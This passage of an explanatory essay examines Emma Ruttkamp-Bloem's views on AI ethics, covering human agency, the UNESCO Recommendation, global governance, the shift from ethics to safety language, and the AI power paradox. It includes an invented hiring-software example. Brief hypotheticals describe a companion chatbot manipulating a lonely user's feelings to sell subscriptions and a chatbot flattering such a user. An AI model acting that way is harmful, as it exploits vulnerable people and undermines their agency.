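Calling the entitlement ethical probably means that people have it whether or not their government recognises it, though her phrase "every citizen" makes this less clear. However, no court has to enforce an ethical entitlement. She also did not say how to divide the duties. The Recommendation's definition of AI actors includes programmers, companies, universities and end-users, so it covers even a pupil who asks a chatbot for help with homework, though the pupil can hardly owe as much as a company.

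She linked agency to a right to integrity, which includes the right not to be manipulated and the right to be the person you want to be. A companion chatbot that plays on a lonely user's feelings to sell a subscription might pass every test for bias and transparency and still violate that right. Speaking about universities, she also said it is unfair and irresponsible to expect technologists alone to explain structural bias or how the AI business model supports geopolitical power. Researchers in law and the humanities have to help, and to understand how the technology works.

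The weakest premise in her argument is the historical claim that AI has "from its inception" been meant to augment what it means to be human without harming its core. Some pioneers of computing did want to augment people. But the goal of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, was to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Such a machine could replace people as easily as help them. Her argument works better as a claim about what AI *should* be for.

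It also relies on a "core" of being human that she did not define. In her last answer she admitted that the question is very hard, and told philosophers to speed up and "pull up our socks". Legislatures can ban some kinds of manipulation without waiting for philosophers to produce a theory of human nature. But harder cases need one, such as deciding whether AI has served or weakened the agency of a student who lets it write all her essays because she prefers it.

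### Shared values and global protection

The institute also asked why AI governance should combine global and local perspectives. Ruttkamp-Bloem answered first that Africa has the lowest median age in the world, and that today's decisions about AI will shape the world its young people live in, so the whole world should take part in making them. She also objected that people who speak of "leaving no one behind" usually have the poor of the Global South in mind. AI puts everyone at risk, she said, and even one place without protection is a problem. She added that international regulation may be the only protection some people have.

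Global rules need values that different cultures can accept. She argued that cultures often share a value but express it differently. Her example was privacy, which people in a collectivist tradition will interpret differently from people in an individualist one, though this does not mean that collectivists take it less seriously. In one country, for instance, a patient alone might decide who sees her genetic test results, while in another her relatives might also have a say because the results reveal something about them. Both countries could still agree to keep the results from an insurer.

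It is hard to tell a different articulation of privacy from a violation of it. A government that reads its citizens' messages could say that its culture understands privacy collectively. Ruttkamp-Bloem gave no test for such cases in the interview, but her bottom line is part of one, since human rights law protects privacy whatever the local tradition. Courts and governments would still disagree about borderline cases.

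Her claim about protection has a more practical problem. The people protected only by international rules are mostly those whose own governments will not protect them, and a voluntary text like the Recommendation takes effect mainly through those same governments. It may still help them indirectly, for example if a company finds it cheaper to build one product that meets the standard and sell it everywhere. Otherwise they would need a binding treaty and a body outside their own country that could hear their complaints.

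## Academic lectures, 2024 to 2026: what AI ethics is for

In her academic lectures, Ruttkamp-Bloem asks what AI ethics is good for, a question she mostly took for granted in her interviews. Her answer depends partly on how ethics differs from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems reliable, under human control and hard to misuse.

### A bad name and a border with safety

In the abstract of her undated PhilTechTalks lecture, "What gives the Ethics of AI its Bad Name?", Ruttkamp-Bloem said she would consider the value of AI ethics amid calls for "responsible" innovation and international regulation. She planned to suggest how ethics can support trustworthy innovation and how it helps uphold human rights law, a theme of her Munich interview. She also planned to suggest how to distinguish ethics from conversations about AI safety while connecting the two.

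The abstract does not explain the bad name. One possible explanation is that AI ethicists as a community paint a one-sided, negative picture of AI, as Königs (2025) argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*. In her own papers, Ruttkamp-Bloem points to a different weakness, that ethics guidelines have little effect. The remedies conflict because she wants ethics to have more influence, but if Königs is right, giving the field more influence as it stands could make things worse.

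Separating ethics from safety while connecting them is also harder than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways in which the two camps deal with each other: they attack each other, ignore each other, coexist in separate compartments, or look for problems to work on together. A division of labour in which ethicists handle fairness and safety researchers handle alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend) is an example of the third. Problems that involve both fields may then be overlooked, such as a chatbot that flatters a lonely user. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk, but this user's problem involves both.

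### "The Future of AI Ethics"

Ruttkamp-Bloem gave her keynote at the AIES conference in Madrid, where AIhub's *What's on the programme at #AIES2025?* (2025) lists it for 22 October 2025. AIhub's *Reflections from AIES2025* (2026) mentions only its title, so the best guide to her argument is the abstract on the AIES site. It begins with a warning that AI ethics may disappear from debates on "responsible AI", and then explains how this came about:

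1. Until about 2020, AI ethics consisted mainly of principles. Organisations produced "reams of documents" with little or no information on how to act on them.
2. Around 2021, people realised that most of these documents had almost no impact. This led to a "technical turn", from the what of AI ethics to the how.
3. The turn culminated in a change of language, from ethics to safety and from harm to risk. She finds this worrying for reasons connected with the "AI power paradox".

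A harm is damage someone suffers, while a risk is a chance of damage, which assessors usually judge by likelihood and severity. If software rejects a qualified applicant because of her age, she has suffered a harm and can ask who is responsible. A company's risk register might record only that such rejections happen in a small share of cases and that the company accepts this. This difference would explain why Ruttkamp-Bloem dislikes the change, though the abstract does not spell it out.

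She proposes focusing instead on the purpose of AI ethics, which she had identified in Munich as human agency. She now describes ethics as a "dynamic reasoning system" that builds resilience against potential harm from AI. Her academic writing distinguishes the moral problem of what the right thing to do is from the ethical problem of how best to work that out. A reasoning system in this sense is a continuing way of working out answers, which people revise as the technology and their circumstances change. Its ultimate aim is to determine the conditions under which societies can thrive with AI, "rather than being focused on regulating the technology".

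Ruttkamp-Bloem had been developing the idea for at least five years. In *The quest for actionable AI ethics* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2020), she argued that guidelines had no significant impact on practice and that ethics should be a "dynamic system". At that stage she based the system on virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character instead of rules or consequences, and wanted it to help people take responsibility for their actions and hold others accountable. In *Re-imagining Current AI Ethics Policy Debates*, Ruttkamp-Bloem, Jembere and colleagues (2022) traced part of the problem to a "Cartesian" vocabulary, named after Descartes, who separated the thinking mind from the physical world.

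The keynote abstract is about what whole societies need and does not mention virtue, so the emphasis seems to have moved from the character of the people who build and use AI to the conditions they live in. The UNESCO Chair she shares funding for, "AI for Community Resilience", has a similar theme. But the abstract leaves open the main practical questions of who would do the reasoning and how to tell a resilient society from one that has merely become used to being harmed.

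### The AI power paradox

Ruttkamp-Bloem does not define the paradox in her abstract or say where the phrase comes from. It very probably comes from *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Ian Bremmer, the president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI. Bremmer later sat with her on the UN advisory body.

The paradox is that AI creates problems for governments and makes those problems increasingly hard to solve. Bremmer and Suleyman give several reasons. AI improves and spreads faster than legislatures can act. The EU needed a decade or more to regulate earlier digital technologies. Power is moving to a handful of companies, and only they understand most of what their models can do. The United States and China could slow AI development, but each fears falling behind the other more than it fears the technology. Most other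 countries cannot compete, so their access to advanced AI depends on a few rich companies and states. Ruttkamp-Bloem makes a similar complaint about Africa.

The paradox could support her worry because testing an advanced model takes access to it, a lot of computing power and specialised staff, and AI companies have the most of all three. If being responsible comes to mean keeping measured risks low, the companies that already hold the power also get to choose the risks, measure them and decide what level is acceptable, without anyone having to ask whether they should hold so much power. Mühlhoff (2025) has a similar concern in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*. He wants ethics to become political, and warns that technical work on fairness can end up as bug-fixing for the industry if ethicists do not confront power.

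But Bremmer and Suleyman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their own paradox. They proposed "technoprudentialism", modelled on the bodies that oversee the global financial system, to identify and reduce risks to global stability without stifling innovation. A scientific panel would advise governments, a second arrangement would restrain the arms race between the United States and China, and a board of experts would respond to crises. Companies would attend the summits and sign the agreements, although states would keep a final veto. Suleyman ran an AI company, so he had an interest in companies taking part.

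The paradox alone therefore does not count against the language of risk. Bank regulators also work with risk, and they can constrain very powerful firms because they can inspect the books. Bremmer and Suleyman want regulators to have comparable access to important AI models. Ruttkamp-Bloem's worry applies most strongly where regulators lack that access and must rely on what companies tell them.

### Do her phases fit the record?

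The start of Ruttkamp-Bloem's history fits well with other sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* dates the era of "AI Principles" to about 2015 to 2020. In early 2021, when Ruttkamp-Bloem places the turn, Stix argued in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy* that such principles often fail to make governments act, and proposed a framework for writing ones that would. However, Stix was writing about how officials develop policy, so the move from what to how was not only technical.

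The boundaries between Ruttkamp-Bloem's phases are less sharp than the abstract suggests, and the phases work better as a history of which kind of work got the most attention. Technical work on fairness was under way well before 2021. AIES and FAccT, the two largest conferences in AI ethics, both began in 2018, and bias in automated decisions is the most common risk in their papers, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh. New lists of principles also kept appearing after 2020, including the Recommendation. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) sorts the field by type instead of by date, into "ethics and AI", "ethics in AI" and "ethics of AI", each with its own questions and experts.

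Her claim that the technical turn culminated in the shift to safety is the most doubtful step in her argument. Concern about AI safety predates the turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2014 book on superintelligence and a 2019 book on controlling AI. The powerful chatbots that arrived from late 2022 would probably have pushed governments towards safety even if no ethicist had designed a fairness test. The turn may still have helped by getting officials used to treating responsibility as something to measure.

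Whether ethics is disappearing depends on which papers one examines. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers, all from AIES and FAccT, with 1,780 safety papers. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the two groups were each year. The groups have been converging, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. If safety were reshaping ethics research, one would expect ethics papers to become more like safety papers. The researchers caution that the groups may be converging only because AI writing tools make all papers sound alike.

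However, Ruttkamp-Bloem was talking about debates on responsible AI, and research papers are only part of those. The evidence from policy is more favourable to her, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes policy debates as now largely divorced from philosophy. It also reports that large technology firms dismantled most of their ethics or safety committees in the 2020s, but that suggests both fields lost influence inside companies.

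### The Recommendation by her own standard

Her criticism of abstract principles could also apply to the Recommendation, which is itself built on values and principles. She has a good defence, because its policy chapters and two assessment tools give governments far more practical guidance than most earlier guidelines did. The Recommendation also calls ethics "a dynamic basis for the normative evaluation and guidance of AI technologies", so part of her alternative was already in the text four years before the keynote.

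The charge of having no impact is harder to answer, because even a finished readiness assessment does not show that the Recommendation has prevented any harm.

Her two criticisms are also hard to satisfy together. The natural way to make abstract principles concrete is to add indicators, checklists and tests, and UNESCO's readiness assessment has many of them. But these are typical products of the technical turn she criticises, and a government could complete every one without asking what kind of society it wants.

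Her statements on regulation are also in tension. In 2023 she argued for global rules, and in Munich she called international law "the bottom line", yet the keynote abstract contrasts her aim with regulating the technology. These positions are compatible if regulation is one means of helping societies thrive and ethics explains what the regulation is for. But the abstract's "rather than" implies a stronger contrast, and a company that opposes regulation could easily quote it.

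### An illustration: software that selects job applicants

The following example is invented, and Ruttkamp-Bloem did not use it. A company receives 10,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and lets software choose whom to interview. The software picks 1,000 men and 600 women.

A risk assessor would compare the selection rates, which are 20 percent for men and 12 percent for women. The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. A long-standing American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so the assessor looks for the cause and finds that the software marks people down for career breaks. After the supplier removes that feature, the software picks 900 women, or 18 percent, and the ratio rises to 0.9. The assessor records the remaining risk as acceptable and arranges yearly retests.

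Someone who started from the why would ask what employers owe applicants, since work is a large part of how people direct their lives. They would also ask whether a rejected applicant can find out the reason and challenge it. If most employers in the city buy the same software, a single bad score could shut an applicant out of her profession, even though every employer passes the test. They might conclude that the company should not let software make this choice at all, whatever the ratio.

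A good risk assessor could raise these points too, but one who had read only safety research might well miss the lack of any way to challenge automated decisions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that almost only ethics papers discuss this topic. Many assessors also take the use of the software as given and ask only how to make it acceptable.

### The case for risk and for overlap

The example also shows an advantage of risk methods. An inspector can check a ratio of 0.6, and a rejected woman can use it in court. Neither can easily use a finding that a hiring process fails to support human agency, because reasonable people could disagree about whether it does. The EU's AI Act relies on this advantage when it classes hiring software as high-risk and requires suppliers to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Once the rules for such systems apply, a regulator can demand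 the evidence and impose a fine. Framing concerns about rights as risks lets the Act turn them into enforceable duties, which the Recommendation cannot do by itself.

Philosophers can also treat risk as an ethical idea in its own right. In *New Paper on Ethical Risk for AI*, Douglas announces an account of this kind that he published with Justine Lacey and David Howard in 2025.

Others reply that the two fields overlap too much for one to replace the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including systems nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The fields often approach the same problem for different reasons. Ethicists want explanations that help a person act on a decision, while safety researchers want to understand and monitor the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the fields work together on these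 problems, which is closer to the "connect" half of Ruttkamp-Bloem's PhilTechTalks abstract than to the warning in her keynote.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a position between the two. It calls technical safety a highly important task that is closely related to AI ethics but not identical to it, and gives five reasons not to frame AI ethics entirely in terms of risk:

- Some ethical considerations do not concern consequences.
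- People disagree about how to evaluate the consequences that do matter.
- Technical discussions of how to avoid risks are not part of ethics.
- Some bad consequences are already happening, so they are not risks.
- Ethics should also offer a positive vision of a future worth wanting.

The last two are close to her own concerns about harm and thriving. None of them implies that safety work displaces ethics.

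Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, suggests a better way to combine the approaches. She divides ethical self-regulation into setting rules, following them and checking compliance, and argues that all three need constant reflection on values. In the hiring example, whoever chose 0.8 as the threshold made a moral judgement about how much inequality to tolerate. The risk assessment should therefore include the why, and the assessor needs the authority to conclude that the company should not use the system.

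This leaves the question of who should make such judgements. Two days before the keynote, a panel at the same conference contrasted "expert-driven risk frameworks" with participatory and rights-based approaches, and AIES's *Panels* (2025) presents the choice as partly about democratic legitimacy. Ruttkamp-Bloem's case is stronger on legitimacy than on the history of the technical turn. Experts can estimate how often hiring software will make mistakes, but they have no special authority to decide which mistakes other people should put up with.

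### The Wageningen keynote

On 5 November 2026 Ruttkamp-Bloem gave a keynote in Wageningen called "AI Ethics as Design for Resistance". The university's recording page, *AI Ethics as Design for Resistance* (Ruttkamp-Bloem, 2026), gives the title, date and starting time, but no abstract or transcript. The title might refer to people resisting harmful AI, to something like the resilience in her Madrid abstract, or to another idea. 4TU.Ethics describes the conference as a response to turbulent times, including climate change, authoritarianism and geopolitical tensions, but that theme is not evidence of what she argued.
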